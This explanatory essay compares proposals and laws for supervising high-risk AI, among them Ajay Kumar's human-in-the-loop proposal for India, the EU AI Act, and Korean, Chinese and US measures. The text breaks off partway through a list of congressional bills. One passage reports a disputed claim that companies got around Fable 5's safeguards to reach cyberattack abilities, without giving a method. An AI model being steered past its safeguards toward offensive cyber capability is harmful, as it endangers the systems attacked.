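# Human-in-the-loop requirements and government supervision for high-risk AI

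## The proposal and its terms

In September 2024 Ajay Kumar, a former defence secretary of India, proposed that AI applications that could do the gravest kinds of harm should be deployed only under government supervision and with a human in the loop. He made the proposal in *Regulation.ai@India*, a short opinion column for the newspaper *Business Standard*. Government supervision means that a public authority controls whether and how a system runs, for instance by permitting it or ordering it to stop. A human in the loop is a person who must act on the system's output before that output has any effect. Kumar's proposal is one sentence long, while the European Union's AI Act has whole articles on such safeguards. Most of the difficulty lies in working out what his sentence would require.

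Kumar joined the Indian Administrative Service, the country's senior civil service, in 1985. He was defence secretary, the top civil servant in the defence ministry, from 23 August 2019 to 31 October 2022 (The Week, *Former defence secretary Ajay Kumar appointed UPSC chairman*, 2025). When the column appeared on 19 September 2024, he was a visiting professor at IIT Kanpur, an engineering institute. In 2025 he became chairman of the UPSC, the commission that recruits India's senior officials.

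Kumar argues for acting soon by comparing AI with data protection. The EU brought in its data protection law in 2018, and India took nearly five more years to pass one. He thinks India must avoid the same delay on AI. The risks he lists are automated cyberattacks, unauthorised surveillance, autonomous weapons, deepfakes, manipulation of public opinion and products that encourage addiction. He thinks India should be especially careful because many of its people came online recently and may be less wary than users in richer countries. He also expects AI to help farming, schooling and health care, and he wants rules partly so that India can have those benefits.

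Most of the harms on his list are intentional, and a human in the loop does little to prevent them because the person approving the output is the one who intends the harm, as when a fraudster makes a deepfake. The requirement is better suited to harms that arise when an organisation with lawful aims relies on a system that makes a mistake.

Kumar also argues, drawing on Gene Rochlin's book *Trapped in the Net*, that people learn by struggling with real problems and that automation takes the struggle away. He offers the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as an example. If he is right, automation makes the person he wants to put in the loop less capable, which weakens his proposed remedy.

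### The framework around the sentence

Kumar calls his scheme a "3-3-3 framework" but identifies only the first "3", a set of three principles: a permissive ecosystem for development, categories based on risk, and accountability and liability. The other two are presumably the three risk levels and the three parties he assigns responsibility to.

Under the permissive principle, the state would place few restrictions on developing AI for legitimate purposes and would encourage good practice in model building, data quality and skills. Almost all the scheme's controls therefore apply at deployment. A company could train a very capable model in India without seeking permission, and serious scrutiny would begin when someone wanted to use it.

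At that point outside professionals would assess the application and assign it to a level:

- For limited risk, developers certify for themselves that they follow established best practice, and they make transparent declarations to users.
- For moderate risk, developers and deployers follow governance practices under norms that a regulator sets, such as removing bias from databases. Third parties audit them periodically.
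- For high risk, the regulator examines the application in detail before deployment, and "stringent oversight mechanisms" apply.

The sorting comes before everything else, and it applies to every application. A firm with a harmless product would still need an outsider's verdict before it could certify itself, which is an odd burden in a scheme that starts from permissiveness. Kumar does not say who would pay the assessors. If the developers did, the assessors would have some reason to sort generously, and an application that they placed one level too low would never reach the regulator's desk. (India's computer emergency agency has since published a similar ladder, running from self-assessment to continuous monitoring, though Legal 500's *CERT-In’s AI Security Auditing Guidelines* (2026) leaves open whether all of it is enforceable.)

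The scheme also has no level for banned applications. In *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, a study for the think tank Carnegie India, Mohanty and Sahu (2024) note that the EU's AI Act sorts risk into four levels. The Act bans applications in the top level, "unacceptable", whereas Kumar's top level is "high". He lists autonomous weapons among the dangers of AI, but his scheme does not ban them outright. Applications too dangerous for ordinary scrutiny may still go ahead under conditions, so those conditions must prevent the harms that the EU tries to prevent with a ban.

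Kumar would hold developers accountable for bias, privacy and proper risk assessment. Deployers would have to monitor the system in use and be able to detect and limit harm quickly, and users would have to understand the system's limits. He says every system should keep an audit trail of its decisions so that investigators can reconstruct what happened, and he calls for compensation for harm. He expects this to create work for risk analysts and AI forensics experts, but insists that the state hire no new inspectors.

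### What the sentence asks for

Kumar attaches his strictest conditions to high-risk applications that "could significantly impact human life, national sovereignty, or public order". These are most naturally read as a subset of the high-risk level, which in effect makes them a fourth level. The sentence has three parts, and each can apply without the others.

The proposal covers AI systems based on their possible impact. "Could" means that no harm need have happened yet, and "or" means that an impact on one of the three interests is enough. Coverage depends mostly on the word "significantly", which is undefined. In Indian law, "public order" means the peace of the community at large, so not every breach of the law affects it, but the term still leaves a great deal to the judgment of whoever applies it.

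Kumar already requires the regulator to examine every high-risk application before deployment, so government supervision of the most serious ones must add something, but he does not say what. It could mean a one-time permit or an official who monitors the system for as long as it runs. "Deployed under government supervision" sounds more like ongoing monitoring, which is far more expensive.

The last part, the mandatory human in the loop, is the only one he explains. He says that "the model must involve human interaction". Taken literally, almost any system would meet this requirement, including a chatbot, which waits for someone to type, and a system that acts entirely by itself after an engineer switches it on.

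The wording is close to a definition from modelling and simulation. AcqNotes' *human in the loop*, a reference entry for people who work in defence procurement, describes a human-in-the-loop model as one that "requires human interaction during runtime". In a flight simulator, the standard example, the trainee pilot is in the loop because the exercise would be pointless without a pilot, and nobody expects the trainee to catch the simulator's mistakes. Machine learning engineers also use the phrase for people who help to build a model by labelling or correcting its data. Their work may end long before the finished system makes a decision about anyone, so they may not be there to catch its mistakes either.

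Kumar probably meant something stronger, since it would be strange to reserve a condition for threats to life and sovereignty if a customer service bot could meet it. But a regulator who copied his explanation into a rule would impose only the weaker version, and a company looking for the cheapest way to comply could take advantage of that.

### In the loop, on the loop and out of it

The stronger meaning concerns control. Suppose a police force puts cameras over the concourse of a large railway station. Software compares each passing face with a watch list of wanted people. When a face matches one closely enough, the software flags that person, and the exit gate can lock in front of them. There are three ways to arrange this.

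- With a human in the loop, the software shows an officer the camera image beside the photograph from the watch list. The gate locks only if she presses a button.
- With a human on the loop, the software locks the gate by itself and tells the officer that it has done so. She watches, and she can open the gate again.
- Under full automation, often called "human out of the loop", the software locks the gate and nobody is watching. The first person to question the match may be the man at the gate.

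The first two arrangements differ in what happens if the officer is away from her desk. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act without her approval, so the man walks out of the station. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless she intervenes, so the gate shuts on him. Requiring her approval protects a man the system has wrongly flagged, but if the man is dangerous, her absence lets him go. A human in the loop is therefore not automatically the safer choice, because it shifts the harm of inattention from the people the system wrongly flags to the people a correct flag would have protected.

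All three arrangements pass Kumar's literal test, because someone at the police force loaded the watch list that morning, which counts as human interaction with the system.

Even the strict definition leaves gaps. It applies to a particular output, and a system usually has several. If the software stores the flagged man's image and location in a police database before the officer has looked at the screen, she is in the loop for the gate but not for the record, which may affect him for longer. She also sees only the people the software flags, so she can correct false alarms but not the software's failure to recognise a wanted man. The definition also sets no minimum time for her review. If the cameras raise 400 alerts an hour, she has nine seconds for each, and she is still formally in the loop if she approves all of them.

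### Who supervises and who oversees

A rule for the camera system has to say which of the parties involved it binds. The provider, which Kumar calls the "developer", is the company that developed and sells the matching software. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, here the police force. The overseer is the person who monitors the system and can reject its output, here the officer at the screen. The decision is about the man at the gate, who has none of these roles.

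Mohanty and Sahu describe separate obligations for developers and deployers as the de facto model, citing the AI Act as an example. Duties are divided this way because each party knows and controls different things. The developer of a facial recognition system knows from testing how often it mistakes one face for another, and can improve it. The deployer chooses the station, the watch list and how many officers monitor the screens. A good product in a badly staffed control room can do as much harm as a poor one, and the developer may never learn of it.

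Kumar is less clear about who the overseer is. He gives duties to developers, deployers and users, and in the station "user" could mean either the officer or the force that employs her. If it means the officer, her only listed duty is to understand the system's limitations and potential consequences. He does not say that she may refuse a match, or that she is protected if she refuses one and turns out to be wrong. NDTV's October 2026 analysis, *India Needs Sector-Specific AI Rules, Not Omnibus Law*, lists more parties: developer, deployer, operator, professional and user, on the ground that the AI system is not a legal person and somebody else must bear the liability.

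Kumar also uses "oversight" in two senses. The regulator maintains "oversight" through audits, and deployers carry out "ongoing oversight" of their systems. It is clearer to call the state's part supervision and reserve oversight for the people who run or review the system. A supervisor decides whether the station may have the cameras, reads the records, and can order the force to switch them off. It may deal with the system only a few times a year and never see any of the faces. An overseer decides whether a particular match is good enough to lock a particular gate.

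A draft from India's telecom regulator would combine human oversight with government supervision by having telecom companies oversee their own AI systems while the regulator supervises the companies. According to *Accountability By Design* (Khaitan & Co, 2026), each company would set up human oversight under a policy approved by its board and file that policy with the regulator within seven working days of its taking effect.

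A system can have human oversight without government supervision, or the reverse. A ministry might license the station cameras after months of study and leave them running with nobody checking the matches. Or an officer might carefully check every match on a system that no authority has ever examined, using a watch list that should not exist. Kumar sensibly asks for both, because the officer cannot tell from individual matches that the whole deployment is a mistake, and the government supervisor is not there to catch a wrong match.

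### One man's opinion

None of this is Indian government policy. Kumar had been out of the defence ministry for almost two years when he wrote the column, and the newspaper noted that the views were personal. His support for a broad framework also differed somewhat from the views Mohanty and Sahu reported two months later. They interviewed seventeen officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars and found broad agreement that India did not need a comprehensive AI law, at least for now. Earlier that year, the government had told companies to get its permission before deploying certain AI models, then withdrew the instruction after sharp criticism.

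His view of the highest-risk systems was less unusual. Many of the same people accepted that specific high-risk uses needed extra rules. By October 2026 the minister for information technology was promising a law and saying that control of AI "has to be in human hands", the Hindustan Times reported in *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law in ‘coming weeks’*.

Whether the proposal would protect anyone depends on two questions that Kumar leaves open. The first is whether the state can find these systems, understand them well enough to refuse some, and monitor the rest after they go into use. The second is whether having a human in the loop makes a system safer, which a supervisor cannot establish just by confirming that an officer is at the screen.

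## Which systems count as affecting life, sovereignty or public order

A state that wants to supervise dangerous AI systems must first decide which ones to cover. It can name the interests it wants to protect and cover any system that threatens them, as Kumar does with human life, national sovereignty and public order. Or it can list particular uses, such as filtering job applications or dispatching ambulances, and cover the systems meant for them, which is mostly what the EU does. A rule based on interests covers a new kind of system as soon as it exists, but a firm can't tell whether its product is covered until somebody has judged the likely effects. With a list, the firm can usually tell in advance, but the rule misses uses that its drafters did not think of.

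### What the words mean in Indian law

Two of the three interests, sovereignty and public order, closely match grounds on which the Indian Constitution allows limits on speech. Article 19(1)(a) guarantees freedom of speech and expression. Article 19(2) lets the state impose reasonable restrictions on it by law, on a closed list of grounds that includes "the sovereignty and integrity of India", the security of the state and public order. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which lets the central government block online content, includes the same three grounds among others.

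Indian courts distinguish public order from law and order. In *Ram Manohar Lohia v. State of Bihar* (1965), the Supreme Court freed a socialist politician detained under wartime rules because the rules allowed detention to maintain public order, but the magistrate's order cited "law and order". Justice Hidayatullah described three concentric circles. The largest is law and order, which any breach of the peace disturbs. Public order is a smaller circle inside it, and the security of the state is the smallest. Two drunks fighting in the street disturb only law and order, but if they belong to rival communities and one tries to stir up communal feeling, public order may be at risk. In *Arun Ghosh v. State of West Bengal* (1970), the Court held that the distinction depends on how far an act's effects reach into the life of the community.

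Sovereignty is harder to apply to software. Parliament added "sovereignty and integrity" to Article 19(2) in 1963, when it was worried about secession movements, so the phrase mainly concerns keeping the country whole. In debates about technology, "sovereignty" often means not having to depend on foreign companies. Foreign software that runs an Indian power grid threatens that independence, but it doesn't obviously threaten the country's unity. Kumar lists cyberattacks and autonomous weapons among his worries, so he may mean something closer to national defence than to either of these.

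Article 19(2) does not mention "human life". Article 21 protects life and personal liberty, and in *Olga Tellis v. Bombay Municipal Corporation* (1985) the Supreme Court held that this includes a person's livelihood. If "life" is read that broadly, it would cover hiring software and welfare checks. Kumar almost certainly means survival and physical safety, but a statute would have to say so.

### Which government would supervise

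The Constitution's Seventh Schedule sorts the subjects of legislation into a Union list, a state list and a concurrent list on which both can legislate. Public order is the first entry on the state list and police the second. Executive power broadly follows the power to legislate, so state governments are ordinarily responsible for keeping order. Kumar asks for "government supervision" but doesn't specify whether the Union or the states should provide it.

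The government responsible for supervision would depend on the system. Police and hospitals are state subjects, electricity is on the concurrent list, and defence and communications belong to the Union. If a state's police used software to watch crowds, the natural supervisor would be the state government that runs the police.

Parliament has nonetheless acted on public order online. Section 69A gives the blocking power to the central government alone, and the usual justification is that the Act deals with communications and only incidentally with public order. A central AI law could rest on a similar argument, since Indian courts look at what a law is mainly about. The argument would be weaker for a provision telling a state's police when they may use a particular tool, so a national supervisor would probably need the states' cooperation for the systems most closely tied to public order.

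### The EU's two routes

Under Article 6 of the EU's AI Act, a system can be high-risk in two ways. One applies to a system that is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the product safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, if those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, counts 20 such laws in *High-risk AI systems*, including those on toys, machinery and medical devices.

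The other route is a list of uses. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* sets it out, the list has eight areas:

- biometrics, such as identifying people at a distance
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential services, including welfare, credit scoring and emergency calls
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the courts and elections

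A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if it has one of the specific uses listed under that area. For example, software that predicts whether a suspect will reoffend may count, but software that schedules police patrols does not. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses without a whole new law.

None of the eight areas specifically covers sovereignty. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which would most easily meet Kumar's second trigger.

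Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider describes in instructions, sales material and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how to apply this test and give dozens of examples. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), the Commission extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July and planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year.

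Under the draft, a system also stays on the high-risk list when a person is added to oversee it. The European Commission reasons that human involvement can't change what a system is for, so the law requires human oversight of high-risk systems but still treats them as high-risk once they have it. An Indian rule based on Kumar's proposal would need the same clause. Otherwise a provider could put a human in the loop, argue that the system no longer threatened anyone's life, and escape government supervision.

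After the EU amended the AI Act in 2026, the duties for listed uses apply from 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that systems already on the market before those dates stay outside the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly. Such systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

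### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) takes some listed systems back out. A provider can claim the exemption if the system does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting scanned documents into text.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
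- It prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

A system needs to meet only one of the four conditions, and there is no further test of how dangerous it is. The conditions are based on the idea that such a system does not materially influence the decision.

Small differences in function can determine whether a system is exempt. Software that sorts visa documents into fixed folders can be exempt, but not if it also labels some of them "less useful", because that involves assessing the evidence. A tool that shows a welfare officer the relevant law is preparatory, but one that recommends an outcome in a specific case is part of the decision, even if the officer is free to reject the recommendation.

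The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means processing personal data to evaluate characteristics such as their health, reliability or behaviour. A provider also cannot qualify for the exemption by splitting a system into parts that seem harmless separately. The European Commission would assess the parts together if their joint output materially influences a decision, and it says the same applies to AI agents that coordinate their actions.

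Kumar's scheme has no such exemption and may need one. The draft leaves a program that transcribes emergency calls off the list because it doesn't evaluate or classify them, but the program could still "significantly impact human life" if it typed the wrong address.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, combines a general test with a list of fields. AI counts as "high-impact" if it can significantly affect or endanger life, physical safety or basic rights and is used in a listed field. The fields include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring, lending and the analysis of biometric data in criminal investigations. The government can add others by decree. Most firms can see from the list that the rule does not apply to them, and the general test excludes trivial tools in the listed fields.

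In China, an online service must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if it has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The authorities used this phrase in 2018 for forums, live streaming and similar services, and later extended it to recommendation algorithms and generative AI. The test is based on the service's power over an audience, so a provider can meet it without intending to influence anyone. It is probably the closest existing test to Kumar's "public order", though it doesn't distinguish disorder from ordinary political persuasion.

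### Four systems compared

The table compares these triggers using four systems: cameras that monitor a crowd for the police, a tool that ranks patients in an emergency department, a general chatbot used during an election, and software that helps control a power grid. It shows whether each trigger would likely cover each system, and the results differ widely. The column for China covers only the opinion and mobilisation test, since other Chinese rules deal with matters such as facial recognition.

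| System | Kumar | EU | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd monitoring | Yes | Not if it only detects movements; yes or banned if it identifies faces | Only if it analyses biometric data for investigations | No |
| Hospital triage | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| General chatbot | Unclear | Depends on how the provider presents it | Probably not | Yes |
| Grid control | Yes | Only with a direct safety function, at a designated operator | Yes | No |

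**Hospital triage** clearly counts as affecting life. The only complication is in the EU, where a triage tool that counts as a medical device may be covered through the product route, which would give it eight more months before the duties apply. Software that books appointments or predicts when a bed will be free is not on the list of emergency uses.

**Crowd monitoring** shows a sharper difference between the triggers. The European Commission places software that detects running, raised arms or a fighting stance outside the law enforcement uses, provided that it does not identify anyone. If the same cameras match faces against a database, they count as a high-risk biometric identification system. Live matching by police in a public place is, with narrow exceptions, one of the nine banned practices listed in *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law. The EU's classification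 therefore depends mostly on what the system does to the individual, whereas Kumar's trigger depends on its effect on the community. A camera system that wrongly reports a riot could send armed police into a peaceful crowd without identifying a face, and Kumar's rule would cover it where the EU's list may not.

The EU classifies a chatbot by its intended purpose, regardless of its effect. A campaign chatbot meant to win votes is on the high-risk list even if it persuades nobody, but a neutral one that tells people where to vote is not. The European Commission says that if a provider presents a system as good for almost everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's purpose will include those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing suggests otherwise. Applied strictly, this could make many general chatbots high-risk, for elections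 and for many other uses on the list. A chatbot whose provider clearly excluded campaigning would not be high-risk on this ground, even if it accidentally shifted votes.

Kumar names the manipulation of public opinion as a danger, but it isn't one of his three interests. A chatbot could quietly tilt an election without disturbing public order. His rule would then apply only if someone argued that the result threatened public order, or interpreted sovereignty broadly enough to include the people's right to choose their government.

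**Grid control** is harder to classify than triage, even though a long blackout kills people, because the EU list covers only "safety components". Under the draft's interpretation, these are software that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, at an operator that a member state has designated as critical. This excludes programs that forecast demand, as well as tools that only guard the grid's networks against hackers, which Kumar would surely want to include.

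The draft's distinction between high-risk and excluded software for detecting anomalies in grid data would be difficult to apply in a real control room. The software is high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown, but excluded when it flags anomalies for a human operator to check, on the ground that it then merely enriches the operator's decision. The draft also excludes systems that warn of coming outages, because a false warning does not cause an outage. This reasoning leaves out missed warnings, which are worse if operators have come to rely on the system.

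Applying the list still requires a lot of judgment. In both exclusions, the presence of a human operator seems to be part of the reason for excluding the system, although the same draft says that human involvement has no effect on classification. Yet the draft covers lie detectors at borders partly because officers may rely on the machine too much.

### Whether "public order" reaches speech

Kumar's rule could limit speech because it borrows a phrase that Indian law uses for that purpose. A nervous official might decide that a chatbot that answers questions about a riot or a disputed place of worship "could" affect public order, which would be enough to require government supervision and a human in the loop. No provider could have a person review every conversation with a popular chatbot. Making the chatbot refuse to discuss the subject would be far cheaper, and users would lose access to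 lawful speech that no official had banned.

Indian courts have spent decades narrowing the phrase "public order". In *Superintendent, Central Prison v. Ram Manohar Lohia* (1960), the Supreme Court required a close connection between speech and disorder, and rejected remote or hypothetical links. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), it struck down section 66A of the Information Technology Act, which had made "grossly offensive" messages a crime. The government had defended the section partly on grounds of public order, but the Court found no sufficient connection. It upheld section 69A in the same judgment, noting that blocking orders require written reasons and follow a set procedure.

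This reply is strong for a statute that silences a known speaker, but weaker for a rule that classifies systems. A court can ask how close a particular speech came to causing a riot, but before a chatbot is deployed there is no speech to assess, so applying the phrase "could significantly impact" is likely to involve the kind of guess that the Court rejected in 1960. Court rulings also take time to change what officials do. Police kept using section 66A for years after the Court struck it down, until the Court ordered them to stop in 2022.

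Reading "public order" narrowly would also limit what the proposal covers. Suppose cameras at a railway station flag an innocent man and the police hold him overnight. He has suffered a serious wrong, but on the *Lohia* test his detention probably doesn't affect public order, because the life of the community goes on as before. His life was not in danger either. If courts read "public order" strictly enough to protect speech, many of the mistakes that a human in the loop is best placed to catch fall outside the rule. The EU and South Korea avoid this problem by protecting fundamental rights directly. Kumar could add liberty as a fourth interest, which would cover the man at the station without broadening the meaning of public order.

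### Who decides

In the EU the provider classifies its own system, and a market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on sale, can check the result. The provider knows the system best but also has the most to gain from a lenient classification. Because the test depends on the purpose the provider describes, the provider can word that description to get the classification it wants. The AI Act prevents some of this by placing the provider's duties on any deployer that puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use. A hospital that buys a general chatbot and uses it to rank emergency patients, for example, takes on those duties.

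Providers sometimes lack the facts to determine whether their system is high-risk. For example, the status of grid software depends on whether the customer is a designated critical operator, which the customer may keep confidential. The European Commission says such a customer can demand compliance in its purchasing terms without giving the reason.

In South Korea, too, the company must first check whether its system is high-impact. It can ask the science ministry to confirm, which suits doubtful cases as long as companies ask.

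Kumar gives the job to third-party professionals. They would be more independent than the provider, at least if the provider wasn't paying them, and they could test a system instead of relying on its description. But his triggers require the wrong kind of expertise. An engineer can estimate how often a triage tool will rank a dying patient too low, but whether a chatbot threatens public order is a legal and political question on which judges have disagreed. An assessor who feared blame would tend to decide that it does.

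A regulator could answer that question with more authority, and people could challenge its answer in court. But it would be deciding which speech tools the government gets to supervise, and it would need a large staff to review every application. Dividing the work is probably more practical. Parliament or the regulator would turn the three interests into a published list of uses and could add to it later. Assessors would apply the list, and the regulator would decide disputed cases and give its reasons. This would cover less than Kumar's sentence does, since a system nobody had foreseen would stay outside until someone amended the list, but assessors would never have to decide on their own what public order means.

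## How governments supervise deployment

A government can supervise an AI system before it goes into use, afterwards, or both. Under a rule of prior permission, nobody may deploy the system until a public agency approves it. Under a stop power, a company can deploy the system without approval, but the agency can later order it to withdraw the system. The choice resembles the one between a human in the loop and a human on the loop, with the agency in the human's role. An understaffed agency delays useful systems along with dangerous ones if it must approve each deployment, and leaves dangerous systems running if it relies on a stop power.

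Kumar does not choose between the two. India had tried prior permission for two weeks in March 2024, six months before his column appeared.

### Prior permission: India, March 2024

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) issued an advisory to online platforms and intermediaries, which are companies that store or carry other people's content, such as search engines and social networks. They had to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users an "under-testing/unreliable" AI model. They also had to report to the ministry within 15 days on what they had done to comply.

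A company that wanted to apply would have had trouble, because the advisory set no test of reliability, no deadline for a decision and no route of appeal. All large language models sometimes make things up, so an official could have called any of them unreliable. In *India's Nimble AI Approach*, a brief for a research institute in Singapore, Nachiappan considers the lack of information about scope and consequences to be the advisory's critical problem.

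The advisory's legal force was weak. MeitY has no general power to license software, so it relied on the due diligence that India's Information Technology Rules of 2021 require of intermediaries. An intermediary that neglects this can lose its "safe harbour", which protects it from liability for what its users post. That gave companies a reason to comply, even though the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said on 4 March that the advisory was not binding. In *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024), the law firm AZB & Partners took the same view of the version that followed, since the ministry had not issued it under any applicable provision of the Information Technology Act. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, added that the 2021 rules do not explicitly count AI models as intermediaries.

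Requiring permission for chatbots by ministry circular would also have raised a constitutional problem. In *Bijoe Emmanuel v. State of Kerala* (1986), a case about schoolchildren who would not sing the national anthem, India's Supreme Court held that the state can restrict free speech only through a law with statutory force, not through departmental instructions. A court would probably have ruled against the ministry on the same ground.

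Critics also disliked the timing. Shortly before a general election, Google's Gemini had angered the government with its answer to a journalist who asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies were "fascist". The Internet Governance Project presents the advisory as a response to that episode and reports warnings of a new "license-raj", the old Indian system in which firms needed official permits to produce almost anything. Start-ups said the rule would put them out of business and favour large firms that could handle the paperwork. The junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, replied on social media that start-ups were exempt, but the ministry never wrote this into the advisory. The exemption would have been odd anyway, because Krutrim, a chatbot from a new Indian company, had just launched with answers full of errors and drew far less official attention than Gemini.

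On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory and dropped both the permission required before release and the report. Platforms still had to warn users that a model's output might be unreliable, label possible deepfakes, and ensure that their AI neither permitted "bias" nor threatened elections. AZB & Partners noted that neither version explained what "bias" meant. The ministry has since made some of these duties binding. Rules in force since 20 February 2026 require platforms to label realistic synthetic media, as King, Stubb & Kasiva's *Who Must Label AI-Generated Content In India?* (2026) explains.

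This is weak evidence against prior permission itself. The advisory had no statute, test or procedure behind it, and a law requiring permission could provide all three.

### Filing and security assessment: China

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to go through assessment and filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This requirement covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The rules do not apply to systems that an organisation builds and uses internally, such as a hospital's own triage tool.

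The company first tests its own model, following a technical document from February 2024 that later became the basis of a national standard. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. It must also answer at least 95% of a sample of harmless questions, so a company cannot pass by making the model refuse everything.

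The company sends the results to the provincial branch of the regulator, which can run its own tests before it passes the file to Beijing. In practice, this "filing" works as a request for permission rather than a notification, because the company waits for a filing number before it launches, and a service without one may have to close.

The regulator counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. Apps that only call on an already filed model go through a lighter registration with local officials. So a state with enough staff can run a permission system without halting its industry. However, the regulator mostly examines speech. The first group of risks in the test covers content that violates "core socialist values", including incitement to subvert the state. A 95% refusal rate is precise, but it depends on which questions officials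 include in the sample.

### Self-assessment and market surveillance: the EU

The EU controls high-risk systems mainly through conformity assessment, which checks whether a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. For seven of the eight high-risk areas listed in the AI Act, the provider does this assessment alone. The provider checks its quality management and technical documents against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the system and enters it in an EU database. A company selling software that screens welfare claims can therefore certify it without official approval or outside review.

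Biometric systems are a partial exception to self-assessment. A provider may assess its own system only if it has fully applied the official European technical standards. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, usually a private organisation, that a member state has approved to test products for a fee. If the system is for police or immigration authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. Products such as medical devices go to a notified body under their own safety laws.

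If a notified body finds that a system does not meet the requirements, it refuses the certificate and gives its reasons, and the provider can appeal. The provider must declare that it has made no parallel application, so it cannot apply to several bodies at once and choose the most lenient. Notified bodies also tell one another about refusals.

Once a system is on sale, the market surveillance authority becomes the main supervisor. It can demand the provider's documents and, if other tests were inconclusive, the source code. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the authority can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it, with a deadline of up to 15 working days. If the provider does nothing, the authority can ban the system from the national market. It can also require changes to a system that meets every requirement of the Act but still presents a risk.

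Supervision depends on the authority learning that something is wrong. A dangerous toy tends to cause visible injuries, but when a welfare system wrongly rejects one claim in fifty, the errors may go unnoticed because the claimants think they were unlucky. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so nobody yet knows how well the authorities will find such cases.

The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, the large models on which companies build chatbots and many other products. Their providers have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider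 whose model passes a threshold of computing power must notify the Commission within two weeks, but does not need its approval to release the model.

### Restriction by letter: the United States

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI security. It directed agencies to develop a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before other partners received them. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on one company.

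The requirement covered Anthropic's new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The department's export-control letter of 12 June barred foreign nationals anywhere from accessing them without a licence, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives its arrival time as 5:21 p.m. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, including users in the United States.

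The letter cited two legal grounds, which lawyers at Mayer Brown analyse in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence, if its product might otherwise reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

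Neither ground fits well. The department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, as opposed to its weights (the numbers that training produces) or its source code. Users of Fable 5 sent questions over the internet and received answers but not the software, and the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that such remote use was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked it. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive struck down.

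The grounds for the export controls on Anthropic's latest models remain disputed. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that gave access to the full cyberattack abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Three days after the order, Hoefer (2026) noted in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the letter was not public and that much of the information came from parties with an interest in the outcome. Outsiders could not tell whether the government had stopped a dangerous product or misjudged a report of minor flaws.

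The department eased the restriction on 26 June, when a second letter let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). According to a Reuters report cited by DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter said that Anthropic had agreed, among other terms, to look proactively for security risks and address them. The company had in effect negotiated its return to the market, and there was no published standard that it had failed on 12 June and met by 30 June.

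The government did show that it could act within days, faster than most permission systems. It apparently had few tools to choose from. 9to5Mac, citing Axios, reports that the administration had already tried and failed to stop the release. No statute existed for this purpose, so it used one written for something else. Hoefer worries more that a series of such orders could become a rule without any debate. Even Anthropic says that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, though through a transparent process set out in statute.

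Several members of Congress now want to supply one, and their bills differ mainly in when the state would step in:

- Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would have the National Security Agency examine powerful models before release, for up to 30 days with a possible 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations first.
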